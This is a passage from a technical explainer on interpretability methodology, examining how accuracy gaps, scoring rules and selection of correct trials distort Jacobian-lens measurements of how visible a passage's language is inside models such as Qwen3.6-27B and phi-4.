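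Visibility also depends on whether the effect points towards the right word. Ostrow and colleagues show that each token's lens vector is a mixture of the directions the lens responds to. A direction contributes more if the lens responds to it strongly and if its effect lines up with that token's row in the unembedding matrix. Neither factor depends on how much of the state's variance the direction explains, so a highly visible word can account for very little of the state.

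To test the theory, Ostrow and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on artificial sequences generated by three hidden variables. When the variables differed in how long they persisted, the lens ranked them in the predicted order in every run. When they differed in how fast they rotated through a ring of eight states, the ranking matched the prediction in every run at one layer and in all but one run at the other. The predictions for context coherence were less exact, because the trained networks showed a narrower range than the theory predicted. The experiments support the theory in small models, but they don't establish how large these preferences are in Qwen or Claude.

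If the theory carries over, it offers another explanation for the missing number words in the line-width experiment. While Claude wraps lines, the number of characters in the current line changes with every token, but to answer a question about the line width, it needs one fixed number. The lens could miss the changing count because the count's effects vary from token to token, and detect the fixed number more easily. Ostrow and colleagues propose a modified lens for quickly changing information. It weights the effects at successive tokens by a wave of a chosen frequency before averaging them, and in their small models it picked out variables that rotated at the matching speed.

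The language of a passage is steadier, but the lens could still miss it in the automatic condition. A direction that makes the model write Korean might raise the scores of words in Korean script without raising the score of the English word "Korean". Mazaheri's scores use only the name of the language, so R_z, L_z and M_z would all be low even if the direction strongly affected the continuation. The Korean item shows no sign of this, since its top entries in the automatic condition were blanks rather than words in Korean script.

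## Why can accuracy differ so much when both tasks need the same variable?

Continuation and lookup both need the language of the passage, but Qwen3.6-27B does much better at the lookup and phi-4 at the continuation. Researchers have measured some possible causes directly. Others are inferred from how the tasks were built and scored.

### How a continuation counts as correct

In the automatic condition, the instruction tells the model to write the next sentence, but Mazaheri scores a forced choice among four tokens instead of having the model generate the sentence. The four tokens are almost certainly the first tokens of the next sentence in the four candidate languages. The passages come from FLORES-200, which has the same sentences in many languages, so the true next sentence exists in every candidate language. Mazaheri also had to discard 46 of 400 items because two of the candidate languages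 began the continuation with the same token.

This rule can mark a good continuation as wrong. Suppose the next sentence begins with "Según" in Spanish and "De" in Swedish. A model about to continue in Spanish might give "El" a probability of 0.20, "De" 0.03 and "Según" 0.01. "De" is also a common way to begin a Spanish sentence, but the scoring counts it as the Swedish answer, so the model gets the item wrong. Discarding items with identical first tokens doesn't prevent this, because "Según" and "De" are different tokens.

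The model might also begin with something other than the sentence itself. The models that Mazaheri tested are instruction-tuned, and such models often start with a line break or a short introduction. In that case, the four candidates share the little probability that remains, and their order may have little to do with the language the model would go on to use.

The scores fit this explanation. Gemma-4-31B finds the right letter for 97.0% of the passages but gets only 36.0% of the continuations right, where guessing would give 25%. It would be strange if a model that infers the language so reliably could hardly ever write in it. In the benchmark's second task, tracking objects as they swap places, accuracy in the automatic condition was 51.0%, where chance is 50%, and Mazaheri doesn't use that condition as a baseline.

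Still, the claim that the model lost marks for valid continuations is an inference. Researchers could test it by letting the model write a full sentence and then identifying the language of that sentence.

### Inferring the language and then using it

In the flexible condition, the model has to infer the language and then look it up. The order of such steps can be visible inside a model. In the spider example from *J-Space*, the lens showed the animal several layers before the number of its legs. A model can fail at either step, or manage each one separately but not both in sequence.

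In the object-tracking task, the model failed to infer z after three swaps, before any further operation was required. Its accuracy was 0.125 in the report condition, half the chance level of 0.25, but 0.915 in the format-matched control. Accuracy that far below chance also suggests that the model consistently favoured a wrong candidate instead of guessing.

In the language task, the report condition tests the inference and the supplied-value condition tests the lookup. Llama-3.1-8B scores 0.995 on the inference and 1.000 on the lookup, but only 0.610 in the flexible condition. The corresponding scores for Phi-4 are 0.970, 0.860 and 0.515.

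One can estimate what the flexible score should be if the two steps succeed or fail independently. If s is the accuracy after the adjustment for the chance floor, the expected accuracy in the flexible condition is

0.25 + 0.75 × s_report × s_supplied

For phi-4, the adjusted accuracies are 0.96 and 0.81, so the expected accuracy is 0.84. Even if the two kinds of failure never fell on the same item, it would be 0.83. For Llama-3.1-8B, the expected accuracy is 0.995. Both models' measured accuracies are far below these figures, so we can infer that most of their errors come from combining the steps rather than from either step alone.

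The lookup may also be easier in the supplied-value condition, because the instruction contains the word "Swedish" and the model can match it with the same word in the table. The instruction in the flexible condition does not name the language, so the model has to search the table using its internal representation of the language. If that representation is in a form that works for continuing the text but not for searching the table, the lookup fails even though the model has inferred the language.

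The report condition is also an imperfect test of inference. Gemma-4-31B scores 0.845 when it has to name the language but 0.970 when it has to give the letter. Since it needs the language to find the letter, it must have inferred the language of some passages even though it failed to name that language correctly.

Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank described the general problem in *Auxiliary Task Demands Mask the Capabilities of Smaller Language Models* (2024), before the Jacobian lens existed. They borrowed the idea from developmental psychology, where a child who has the ability being tested may still fail because of the test's incidental demands. They found that models scored lower on more demanding tests of the same ability, especially models with fewer parameters and less training data.

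Mazaheri's results only partly fit this pattern. Qwen3.5-9B scores 0.420 in the flexible condition, while the larger and newer Qwen3.6-27B scores 0.940. But phi-4, which has about 14 billion parameters, does worse than Llama-3.1-8B.

### The form of the answer

Some differences in accuracy come entirely from the scoring rule. Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.144 when graded on its most probable token and 0.955 under forced choice, although its internal states and probabilities were the same. The most probable token was often a blank line, and the right answer was the second most probable.

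Whether the scoring uses a word's token with or without its leading space can have a similar effect. On one model, Mazaheri counted either 0 or 10 correct answers out of 36, depending on which version was used.

A scoring rule distorts a comparison if it affects one task more than the other. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a case of this in the fully trained Pythia-6.9B, an open language model. On prompts such as "The author that admires the senators", the model gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one 75% of the time. But the right verb was never the most probable token in the whole vocabulary, probably because many other words could follow. When the task was to give the larger of two numbers, the model gave the right number a higher probability than the wrong one 63% of the time, and the right number was the most probable token almost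 as often.

Pythia-6.9B does better at verbs than at numbers when scored on a choice between two options, but worse when only its top token counts. Many next words are acceptable in the verb task and in continuing a passage, while the number task and a table lookup each have one right answer. Scoring only the top token would therefore probably lower accuracy more in the automatic condition, where the model continues a passage, than in the flexible condition, where it looks up a table entry.

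Forced choice avoids this problem, but it can't correct a model that leans towards one of the candidates whatever the question is.

### A misplaced threshold

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, studied an extreme case of such a lean toward one answer. They asked a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether a conclusion followed from the premises of a logical argument. They used 600 arguments, covering 30 logical structures in each of 20 subject areas. Each argument appeared once with its true conclusion and once with a conclusion made invalid by a single edit, usually adding or removing a negation. The model answered "YES" to all 1,200 questions, so it scored 50%. It still answered "YES" every time when the researchers reversed the order of the options in the prompt.

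Under forced choice, a yes/no answer depends on a single number, the margin:

m = score for YES − score for NO

The model answers yes if the margin m is above zero. All of Qwen3-0.6B's margins were above zero, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above it. But the margins still carried information about the right answer. A randomly chosen valid conclusion had a higher margin than a randomly chosen invalid one with a probability of 0.887. This probability is called the AUC, and it would be 0.5 if the margins carried no information.

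Villuri and colleagues therefore moved the threshold from zero to about 2.93. A valid conclusion with a margin of 3.4 would still get a yes, but an invalid one with a margin of 2.4 would now get a no. They chose the threshold on 29 of the logical structures, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every structure. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0% without any change to the model. Placing the threshold at the median margin worked equally well, and this requires knowing only that half of the conclusions are valid.

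Adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect. It moved the average margin to within 0.01 standard deviations of zero and raised accuracy to 81.9%. The order of the margins stayed broadly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.79 between the two prompts. The examples therefore seem to have helped mainly by shifting the model's lean towards yes rather than by improving its logic.

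To find out how general this is, the researchers tested all 120 combinations of five models, three phrasings, four sets of answer labels and two option orders. In the 90 configurations whose labels were meaningful words, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero, with a Spearman correlation of −0.93. Once the average margin was more than about two standard deviations from zero, accuracy was at chance, however capable the model was.

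Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because half of the conclusions are valid and accuracy must be 50% whenever all the margins fall on one side of zero. The stronger evidence is that AUC, which depends only on the order of the margins, varied two to eight times less across prompts than accuracy did for each model. When the researchers corrected the threshold, the standard deviation of Qwen3-4B's accuracy across prompts fell from 0.107 to 0.022, so most of that model's apparent sensitivity to wording was a shift in the threshold.

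The other 30 configurations used arbitrary symbols. For example, the model had to answer B if the conclusion followed and A if it didn't. In some of these configurations, the larger models' margins reversed. With one option order, Qwen3-4B had an AUC of 0.03, which means that the invalid conclusion nearly always had the higher margin, and changing the threshold can't correct that. An AUC so far below 0.5 also shows that the model distinguished valid from invalid conclusions but attached the wrong symbols to them. The flexible condition also requires the model to convert an internal variable into a symbol that the prompt defines, so this result is further evidence that the added operation can fail even when the model has the variable.

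A model can also have a well-placed threshold and still lose accuracy because of the form of its answers. When the researchers let the models write freely, Qwen3-8B scored 84.8% and the smaller Qwen3-4B scored 93.2%. The larger model scored lower mainly because 113 of its 1,200 written answers contained neither "YES" nor "NO". Under forced choice, Qwen3-8B scored 94.3% and Qwen3-4B scored 92.3%.

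Villuri and colleagues measured the threshold problem in logic questions. Its contribution to the gap between automatic and flexible tasks is an inference, but the lookup task shows signs of a similar bias. When Mazaheri overwrote parts of the model's internal states, the model could no longer solve the lookup, and its answers were spread unevenly over the symbols. The rates for individual symbols ranged from 0.061 to 0.460, where an even spread over four candidates would give 0.25. An intact model that is unsure of the language might default to the same symbols.

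A bias toward one answer could also raise accuracy. In the format-matched control, a model that always answers no would score well above the 0.50 floor if few passages contain a question mark.

### Information that the output doesn't express

In the threshold case, the right answer was recoverable from the model's output scores. An internal state can also contain information without affecting those scores in the right way. The unembedding matrix, which turns the final state into scores, is learned during training, so early in training the scores might not yet reflect what the state contains.

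He and colleagues tested this with readout swaps. They took the final state h from one stage of training, t, and scored it with the unembedding matrix from another stage, s:

m(t, s) = h_t · (w_s,right − w_s,wrong)

Here, w_s,right and w_s,wrong are the matrix rows for the right and wrong answers. The right answer scores higher if m is above zero. The state stays the same, so any change in the answer comes from the matrix.

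After 1,000 of its 143,000 training steps, Pythia-1B gave "is" a higher probability than "are" as the next word after "The keys to the cabinet". Applying the unembedding matrix from the end of training to the same hidden state made "are" more likely. Across the full set of such prompts, this swap raised accuracy from 0.800 to 0.925. But when the researchers first rotated the final matrix to match the early one as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 0.566. The improvement therefore depends on how the two matrices line up, and it is weak evidence that the early matrix kept the model from outputting an answer that the hidden state already contained.

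Earlier in training, at step 512, a probe could tell with 0.93 accuracy from Pythia-6.9B's final state whether the subject was singular or plural, but the model chose the right verb only half the time, which is chance. Replacing its matrix with those from other intermediate stages didn't help, since even the best scored 0.49. The state contained the information, but not in a form that any of those matrices could use, so an outdated matrix can't fully explain the gap.

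The swaps worked better for predicting ordinary text. When the researchers scored Pythia-1B's states from step 256 with the matrix from step 1,000, the correct next token became about 4.5 times as probable (geometric mean). However, only 2.3% of the predictions were in English, and the later matrix made those worse.

He and colleagues also trained models with 31 million parameters, varying how fast the unembedding matrix learned. The slower it learned, the larger the early gap between what a probe could recover from the state and what the model's output expressed. All the gaps closed by step 2,048. The experiment shows that the matrix can cause such a gap, but only early in the training of a very small model.

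Mazaheri tested fully trained models, so an undeveloped matrix probably explains little of the difference between continuation and lookup. But some gaps persist after training. The final Pythia-6.9B model chose the right verb only 75% of the time after a clause such as "that admires the senators", although a probe could identify the subject's number perfectly. When the clause had the form "that the senators admire", the model chose correctly 91% of the time. Both sets used the same verbs, so the answer words alone can't account for the errors.

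Finished models also show a large gap when they compare numbers. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. The models answered 50% to 70% of the questions correctly, and guessing would give 50%. A linear probe on their internal states identified the larger number 93.5% to 98.9% of the time. The models made no such errors when both numbers were in the same notation.

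The two figures come from slightly different prompts. The models saw one worked example before they answered, while the researchers trained and tested the probe on prompts without one. Some of the low scores also reflect a bias towards one position. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always gave the second number, whatever the values were. When the researchers swapped the numbers in the worked example, Llama-2-7B always chose the position that was correct in the example. Its score of about 50% therefore resembles that of the model that always answered yes.

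This lean doesn't explain all the errors. Every model improved when given up to five worked examples in which the right answer alternated between the two positions. But the open models were still at about chance when the two numbers differed by less than about 7%.

Further training raised the average accuracy of the seven models from 57.3% to 91.6%, even though Yuchi and colleagues adjusted only two of the matrices in each attention layer and left the unembedding matrix unchanged. This suggests that the unembedding matrix could already express the comparison, and that before the extra training the models lacked a way to bring the result to the output in a usable form.

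Timing may explain part of the difference. Across the seven models, probe quality in the first three layers predicted how well the model answered, and Yuchi and colleagues speculate that information that becomes clear only in late layers comes too late for the model to use. The same could happen in the flexible condition if information about the language reaches the query position after the layers that search the table, though neither study tested this.

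### Causes in the model and causes in the scoring

The first-token rule for continuations, the top-token rule and the choice of a token with or without a leading space are part of the scoring, so they change which answers count as correct but not the model's internal states. Other causes lie in the model, which can fail to use an inferred language in a lookup or can hold information in its internal state that the unembedding matrix can't express. A misplaced threshold involves both the scoring and the model, because the model would answer yes every time, but a researcher can recover many of the right answers from the same output scores.

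The distinction matters for visibility because the language may be fully present at the query position even when the scoring alone makes a trial fail.

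## How does an accuracy gap distort measured visibility?

Researchers usually average visibility over every trial in a condition, including those the model got wrong, so the average depends partly on how often the model fails.

In the simplest case, the task itself has no effect on visibility. In both conditions, the language's name has an average visibility of R_c when the model answers correctly and R_w when it answers wrongly. If a is the model's accuracy, the average over all trials is

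average visibility = a R_c + (1 − a) R_w

and two conditions with accuracies a₁ and a₂ differ by

(a₁ − a₂)(R_c − R_w)

Qwen3.6-27B has an accuracy of 0.940 in the flexible condition and 0.615 in the automatic one. If R_c were 0.98 and R_w were 0.88 in both conditions (invented values), average visibility would be 0.974 in the flexible condition and 0.9415 in the automatic one. The language would seem 0.0325 more visible in the flexible condition entirely because of the accuracy gap.

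Since R_z lies between 0 and 1, R_c and R_w can't differ by more than 1, so an accuracy gap of 0.325 could produce a difference of up to 0.325 in measured visibility. Mazaheri reports a main effect of 0.0891 between the flexible condition and the control, and the model was equally accurate in both. For an accuracy gap of 0.325 to produce an effect of that size, R_c and R_w would have to differ by 0.274, which means the language's name would have to rank about 68,000 places lower on wrong trials, on average.

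The distortion can be much more serious on L_z, the logarithmic rank. Suppose the name ranks first on correct trials and 1,156th on wrong ones. An accuracy gap of 0.325 then produces a difference of only 0.0015 in R_z but about 1 in L_z, which looks like a tenfold improvement in rank.

### Why visibility can be higher on wrong trials

The bias favours the more accurate condition only if visibility is higher on correct trials, which depends on why the model fails. *Represented but misread* (2026) divides a model's judgement into two steps, encoding the text in an internal state and then turning that state into an answer. If the model fails to encode the language, R_w will be low. If it encodes the language but fails afterwards, R_w may be as high as R_c, in which case the accuracy gap creates no bias. The same is true if the scoring rule rejects a good answer.

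R_w can also be higher than R_c. In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) gave Llama2-7B 568 prompts such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is". The model has to identify the mother, Maria, before it can name her husband, Leopold. The researchers compared the model's rankings of the right answer, the intermediate person and the first person's own spouse. The right answer ranked highest on 52.3% of the prompts and the intermediate person on 42.4%.

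When the model wrongly preferred the intermediate person, it drew more heavily on the state at the word "mother", where its upper layers had already computed "Maria". This information reached the end of the prompt around layer 28, so only the last few layers could use it to find the husband. Those layers raised the score for "Leopold", but the score for "Maria" rose more. A study measuring the visibility of the intermediate name would probably have scored these failures higher than the successes.

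The language lookup could fail similarly. The model might identify a passage as Spanish but not find the letter, with the word "Spanish" dominating its state at the query position. Under forced choice, the researcher would then record a wrong letter on a trial where the language was highly visible. This is an inference, because Yu and colleagues measured effects on the model's own output scores rather than with a Jacobian lens.

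Other papers on two-step questions disagree about whether the intermediate entity is weaker on failed trials. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes Llama 2 models that reliably recalled the intermediate entity but often failed to apply it in the next step. *CaKE* (2025) suggests that the entity may be present but too weak to trigger the next step. In that case, visibility would be lower on wrong trials. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attributes failures either to insufficient recall of the facts or to insufficient extraction of the answer from what the model recalled.

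Uncertainty can also raise visibility. If the model is uncertain between Spanish and the other three languages in the table, all four names may rise towards the top of the lens's list. R_z barely distinguishes fourth place from first, so a trial on which the model narrowed the answer to four languages and then output the wrong one would get a nearly perfect score.

Difficulty might have a similar effect even on trials that the model gets right. On a hard item, the model may still be working out the language in layers where it would already have moved on to the letter on an easy item. The name's average score over many layers would then be higher on the hard item. No one has tested this in the language task.

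### A difference that Mazaheri refused to interpret

Qwen3.5-9B had an accuracy of 0.420 in the flexible condition and 0.985 in the format-matched control, yet its measured visibility (R_z) was 0.2602 higher in the flexible condition. Mazaheri rejected the comparison as confounded because it failed an accuracy check. The paper says the 0.2602 difference would have been its largest visibility effect, although it also reports a difference of 0.2931 between the report condition and the control on the same model.

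The accuracy gap can raise or lower the flexible condition's measured visibility, depending on whether R_c is higher than R_w. If it is, failures lower visibility, so the gap should have made the flexible condition look less visible. The true effect would then be larger than 0.2602, and the check would have been too strict. But R_c may not be higher than R_w in a two-step task. If R_c were 0.88 and R_w were 0.98, the accuracy gap alone would make the flexible condition look more visible by 0.0565.

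The gap could account for all of the 0.2602 only if R_w exceeded R_c by 0.46, which seems too much, so some of the difference may be a real effect of needing the language. The simple formula is also a poor fit for this comparison, because the control question is about a question mark. A wrong answer to it is no evidence that the model failed to identify the language, so there is no reason to expect either R_c or R_w to be the same in both conditions.

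An earlier run on the object-tracking task, with three swaps, had passed Mazaheri's check even though it was uninterpretable. Accuracy was 0.125 in the report condition, below the chance floor of 0.25, and 0.915 in the control. The analysis still produced a conclusion about visibility because it compared accuracy with one fixed number for all conditions. Mazaheri then added a separate chance floor for each condition. With one swap, accuracy was 0.975 in the report condition and 0.940 in the control, and the comparison was usable.

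The visibility score also tracks only the right value. If a model consistently favours a wrong candidate, such as the object's location before the last swap, the score could be low even when the lens clearly shows the value the model is using.

### Why not keep only the correct trials?

Discarding the wrong trials brings accuracy to 100% in both conditions, but it may leave different items in each, because the condition affects which items the model gets right.

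The table below gives an invented example with 100 easy and 100 hard passages. In this example, visibility depends only on the passage, not on the task or on whether the model succeeds. The overall accuracies match those of Qwen3.6-27B.

| | Easy passages | Hard passages | All passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility in both conditions | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Correct answers, flexible | 98 | 90 | 188 of 200 |
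| Correct answers, automatic | 93 | 30 | 123 of 200 |

Over all trials, visibility is 0.94 in both conditions, which is the right result. On correct trials alone, it is 0.942 in the flexible condition and 0.966 in the automatic one. Hard passages make up 48% of the correct trials in the flexible condition but only 24% in the automatic one, so discarding the incorrect trials makes visibility appear 0.024 higher in the automatic condition, which is the less accurate of the two.

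Statisticians call this collider bias. *The magnitude and direction of collider bias for binary variables* (2016) defines it as bias in the association between two variables that arises from conditioning on an outcome that both variables, or their causes, affect. Here that outcome is a correct answer, which depends on both the condition and the difficulty of the passage.

The same problem can arise in medical trials. *Defining and Estimating Intervention Effects for Groups* gives an example in which an aggressive treatment reduces kidney failure but doesn't change anyone's risk of a heart attack. If we compare only patients with kidney failure, the treatment appears to change that risk, because it affects who ends up in that group.

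Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, derive the exact size of the change. They studied a different score, but the identity holds for any score R:

average R on correct trials − average R on all trials = Cov(R, C) / P(C = 1)

C is 1 on a correct trial and 0 on a wrong one, P(C = 1) is the accuracy, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if R tends to be higher on correct trials. In the table, the change from keeping only correct trials is 0.002 in the flexible condition and 0.026 in the automatic one. A comparison between conditions is unaffected only if this change is the same in both.

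Pan and Pan also measured how large the change can be in practice. They gave models arithmetic problems, changed an intermediate value in each, and checked whether the new answer was right for the changed version. GLM-5.3 gave the right new answer on 50.7% of 1,000 problems, but on 58.1% of those whose original version it had solved. The three other models with imperfect accuracy also scored higher on the problems they had solved, by 1.6 to 6.0 percentage points, though two of those differences could be due to chance.

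Pan and Pan recommend using all trials whenever the score can be measured on each one. Visibility meets this condition, because a researcher can apply the lens whether or not the model answers correctly. But averaging over all trials brings back the bias from mixing right and wrong answers.

The selection can be severe in studies of multi-step questions. Liu and colleagues ran their main analyses only on questions that the model answered correctly. Among the questions for which GPT-J-6B knew every individual fact, it correctly answered 44% of the two-step questions and 19% of the four-step ones. The four-step questions in a comparison are therefore a much more selected group than the two-step ones. Part of any difference between them could come from this selection, though this doesn't show that the paper's conclusions are wrong.

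Keeping only the passages that the model gets right in both conditions would make the items the same across conditions again. With accuracies of 0.940 and 0.615, this would leave between 55.5% and 61.5% of the passages, and the result would apply only to passages that the model gets right in both.

### Correct answers can rest on different amounts of evidence

Even with identical passages, the model can answer correctly without identifying the language, because a guess among four candidates is right a quarter of the time. Suppose visibility is 0.98 when the model has worked out the answer and 0.88 when it guesses. At the same two accuracies, lucky guesses make up about 2% of correct trials in the flexible condition and 21% in the automatic one, so average visibility on correct trials is 0.978 and 0.959, respectively. Keeping only correct trials therefore reduces the spurious difference from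 0.043 to 0.019.

Here the filter leaves the more accurate condition ahead, but in the table of easy and hard passages it put the less accurate one ahead. Both effects could occur in the same data, and a researcher who sees only the filtered averages can't tell which is larger.

Consciousness researchers have tried to remove the effect of lucky guesses from their measurements. In a 2009 experiment, Lamy, Salti and Bar-Haim recorded electrical brain activity while people reported which of four quadrants a briefly shown target was in and whether they had seen it. People were more accurate when they had seen the target, so the researchers compared only correct trials. They then estimated how many of the correct answers on unseen targets were lucky guesses and removed the contribution of those trials, assuming that brain activity is the same during a lucky guess as during a wrong answer.

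Morales, Chiang and Lau (2015), in *Controlling for performance capacity confounds in neuroimaging studies of conscious awareness*, prefer signal detection theory and reject the sharp division between perceiving a target and guessing. In signal detection theory, the strength of the evidence varies continuously, and a correct answer shows only that the evidence fell on the right side of a threshold. When they simulated 10,000 trials using this theory, correcting for lucky guesses hardly changed the result, and most of the difference due to performance remained.

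If visibility rises with the strength of the model's evidence, an accuracy gap will still make visibility differ between conditions after the researcher removes every wrong answer. In a simplified two-choice task, suppose the evidence is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the model answers correctly whenever the evidence is above zero. Accuracies of 0.940 and 0.615 then correspond to average evidence of 1.55 and 0.29. On correct trials alone, the averages are 1.68 and 0.91, so about three fifths of the difference remains.

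Morales and colleagues propose a correction that scales the weaker brain response up to match the stronger one. It worked better in their simulations, but it assumes that the brain response grows in proportion to the evidence, and there is no obvious reason why a word's rank under a lens should. Morales and colleagues conclude that researchers should match performance in the experiment itself when possible.

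### Why regression may not help

A researcher could instead keep all trials and adjust for accuracy with a regression:

visibility = b₀ + b₁ × flexible + b₂ × accuracy

Here "flexible" is 1 in the flexible condition and 0 in the other, so b₁ estimates the difference between the conditions at equal accuracy. The model's accuracy has to be calculated over a group of trials, such as all passages in one language. On a single trial the answer is either right or wrong, and adjusting for that means comparing correct trials only with correct ones and wrong trials only with wrong ones, which brings back the selection problem.

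The adjustment also requires the range of accuracy across groups to overlap between the two conditions. Suppose Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy ranged across languages from 0.30 to 0.55 in the flexible condition and from 0.95 to 1.00 in the control. There would be no data between 0.55 and 0.95, so the regression would have to assume that the relationship between accuracy and visibility stayed linear across that range.

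The result would depend heavily on this assumption. For the Qwen3.5-9B comparison, the adjusted difference is

b₁ = 0.2602 + 0.565 × b₂

The adjusted difference is 0.373 if b₂ is 0.2 and 0.147 if b₂ is −0.2. If b₂ is −0.6, the difference is −0.079, which reverses the conclusion. If the only data are the two condition averages, every value of b₂ fits them equally well.

Results from other models don't give a reliable value for b₂ either. Mazaheri compared the supplied-value condition with the control on four models. On phi-4, accuracy was 0.130 lower in the supplied-value condition, but visibility was 0.178 higher. On Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 0.320 higher and visibility 0.029 higher. On Gemma-4-31B, accuracy was perfect in both conditions, yet visibility was 0.059 lower. No straight line fits these results well, probably because the models differ in more than accuracy.

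Adjusting for item difficulty could avoid some of these problems, but researchers rarely have a complete measure of difficulty. Pan and Pan reweighted GLM-5.3's solved problems by the number of operations the researchers could alter. This removed only 23% to 34% of the selection effect, so something else caused the rest.

### A word that appears in only one prompt

The lookup table can also produce an artefact that makes the flexible condition look more visible, even when accuracy is equal. If only the flexible prompt included the table, the lens could pick up the printed name of the language on every trial, including those the model gets right.

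Mazaheri's code therefore checks that either all of an item's prompts name the language or none do. Deliberately breaking this rule raised the difference in R_z between the flexible condition and the control from 0.0891 to 0.1126, so about a fifth of the larger figure was spurious.

The printed word may not account for the whole increase, however. In the version that broke the rule, accuracy also differed between the two conditions, at 1.000 and 0.875 instead of 0.940 in both. By the mixture formula, that gap of 0.125 could produce all of the extra 0.0235 if R_c and R_w differed by 0.188, and a little over half of it if they differed by 0.10, the invented figure from the start of this section.

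## Which designs remove the confound, and does the effect survive them?

Neither discarding wrong trials nor using regression reliably corrects for an accuracy gap, so it is better to compare tasks that the model performs equally well. Continuing the passage is a poor baseline because Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy is 0.325 lower on that task than in the flexible condition. For the main comparison, Mazaheri therefore replaced the automatic condition with the format-matched control, which asks whether the passage contains a question mark.

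### A baseline with the same accuracy

Mazaheri ran both conditions on 200 items and kept every trial, including those the model answered incorrectly. Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy was 0.940 in each condition, but visibility was still higher in the flexible condition, by 0.0891 in R_z and by 2.79 in M_z, the log-probability margin. If the logarithms are natural, the difference in M_z means that the probability of the language's name relative to the control words was about 16 times as high in the flexible condition as in the automatic one.

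Mazaheri estimated the uncertainty with a paired bootstrap, which draws 200 items at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference. Each item is drawn with all of its prompts because the conditions share a passage. Over 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results range from 0.0799 to 0.0983 for R_z and from 2.57 to 3.01 for M_z.

The accuracies are equal in this sample, but the interval for their difference runs from −0.045 to 0.045. By the mixture formula, a gap of 0.045 could change average R_z by at most 0.045, about half of the measured effect, and only if the language's name were at the top of the list on every correct trial and at the bottom on every wrong one. If R_z differed by 0.10 between correct and wrong trials, the same gap would change the average by only 0.0045. M_z gives stronger evidence against a mixture effect. For an accuracy gap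 of 0.045 to produce a difference of 2.79, the margin would have to differ by 62 between correct and wrong trials, a factor of about 10²⁷ in relative probability.

Adjusting for guessing makes the match less exact, with accuracies of 0.920 in the flexible condition and 0.880 in the control. Mazaheri points out that this difference of 0.040 lies within the interval for the raw accuracies. However, the adjustment also increases the uncertainty, because it multiplies any error in the control's accuracy by 2 and any error in the flexible condition's by 1.33. If mistakes in the two conditions are independent, the interval for the adjusted gap is roughly −0.04 to 0.12. A gap of 0.12 could explain the whole effect in R_z only if the language's name ranked about 184,000 places lower when the model guessed than when it did not, which is hard to believe because the name is printed in every prompt.

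A simple difference in success rates therefore can't explain the result. But the flexible condition differs from the control in more than one way. To find the letter, the model has to infer the passage's language and search a table that contains language names, while the control requires neither step. The search alone might raise those names in the lens, including the name of the passage's language.

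Using the control task as the baseline instead of the automatic task also changes the comparison, from one between two uses of the language to one between a task that needs the language and a task that doesn't. A positive difference between the flexible and control tasks is compatible with Anthropic's distinction, but it would also appear if every task that needs the language, including continuation, made the language more visible.

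### Supplying the language

The supplied-value condition separates the table search from the inference. When the instruction supplies Swedish for a Spanish passage, the researcher still measures the visibility of "Spanish". If the table search alone made "Spanish" more visible in the flexible condition, the supplied-value condition should show the same increase.

Mazaheri ran this comparison on four models, with 200 items each. The differences in the table are in R_z, and none of their intervals includes zero.

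| Model | Accuracy, flexible | Accuracy, supplied-value | Visibility, flexible minus supplied | Visibility, supplied minus control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.940 | 1.000 | 0.0504 | 0.0387 |
| Phi-4 | 0.515 | 0.860 | 0.0429 | 0.1778 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.610 | 1.000 | 0.0346 | 0.0292 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.970 | 1.000 | 0.0855 | −0.0585 |

Visibility was higher on all four models when the model had to infer the language, in both R_z and L_z, but the order of the models by size of difference changed between the two measures. Gemma-4-31B has the largest difference in R_z but the smallest in L_z, at 0.17, which corresponds to a place only about 1.5 times higher in the list. For Llama-3.1-8B, the difference in L_z is 1.54, or a place about 35 times higher.

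The accuracy gap reappears in this comparison, at 0.390 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.345 on phi-4. Both gaps are larger than the 0.325 gap that made continuation an unsuitable baseline on Qwen3.6-27B. Mazaheri refused to interpret a comparison on Qwen3.5-9B with a gap of 0.565, yet counts Llama-3.1-8B and phi-4 as replications.

The flexible condition is the less accurate one here, so the accuracy gap makes the effect look smaller if visibility is lower on wrong trials and larger if visibility is higher on them, as it may be in a two-step task. A mixture effect could explain the whole difference if R_z were higher on wrong trials than on correct ones by 0.089 on Llama-3.1-8B and by 0.124 on phi-4, and neither figure is implausible. R_z would have to be 0.84 higher on Qwen3.6-27B and 2.85 higher on Gemma-4-31B, and the second figure is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1. The evidence from Qwen and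 Gemma is therefore much better, although their supplied-value accuracy is at its ceiling.

Even with equal accuracy, visibility could differ between the flexible and supplied-value conditions because it is unusually low in the supplied-value condition. The instruction in that condition tells the model to treat the language as Swedish, so "Swedish" may displace "Spanish" in the state at the query position. Gemma-4-31B's results fit this explanation. Its visibility was 0.0855 higher in the flexible condition than in the supplied-value condition, but about two thirds of that difference (0.0585) is the amount by which the supplied-value condition fell below the control. Visibility in the flexible condition was only 0.0270 higher than in the control. On Qwen3.6-27B, M_z was also lower in the supplied-value condition than in the control, by 1.26, although R_z was higher.

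Mazaheri treats the sign changes in the last column as a reason not to estimate the lookup's own contribution. Researchers could test the displacement explanation by also measuring a language from the table that is neither the passage's nor the supplied one, such as Turkish. A rise in "Turkish" would show the effect of searching the table, and a fall in "Spanish" relative to "Turkish" would suggest displacement.

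### Why the effect can't be divided into shares

The two differences for Qwen3.6-27B add up to the main effect of 0.0891. It is tempting to conclude that the lookup causes 43% of the effect and the inference 57%, but these shares depend on the order in which one adds the two demands to the control:

| Order | Change from the first demand | Change from the second demand |
|---|---|---|
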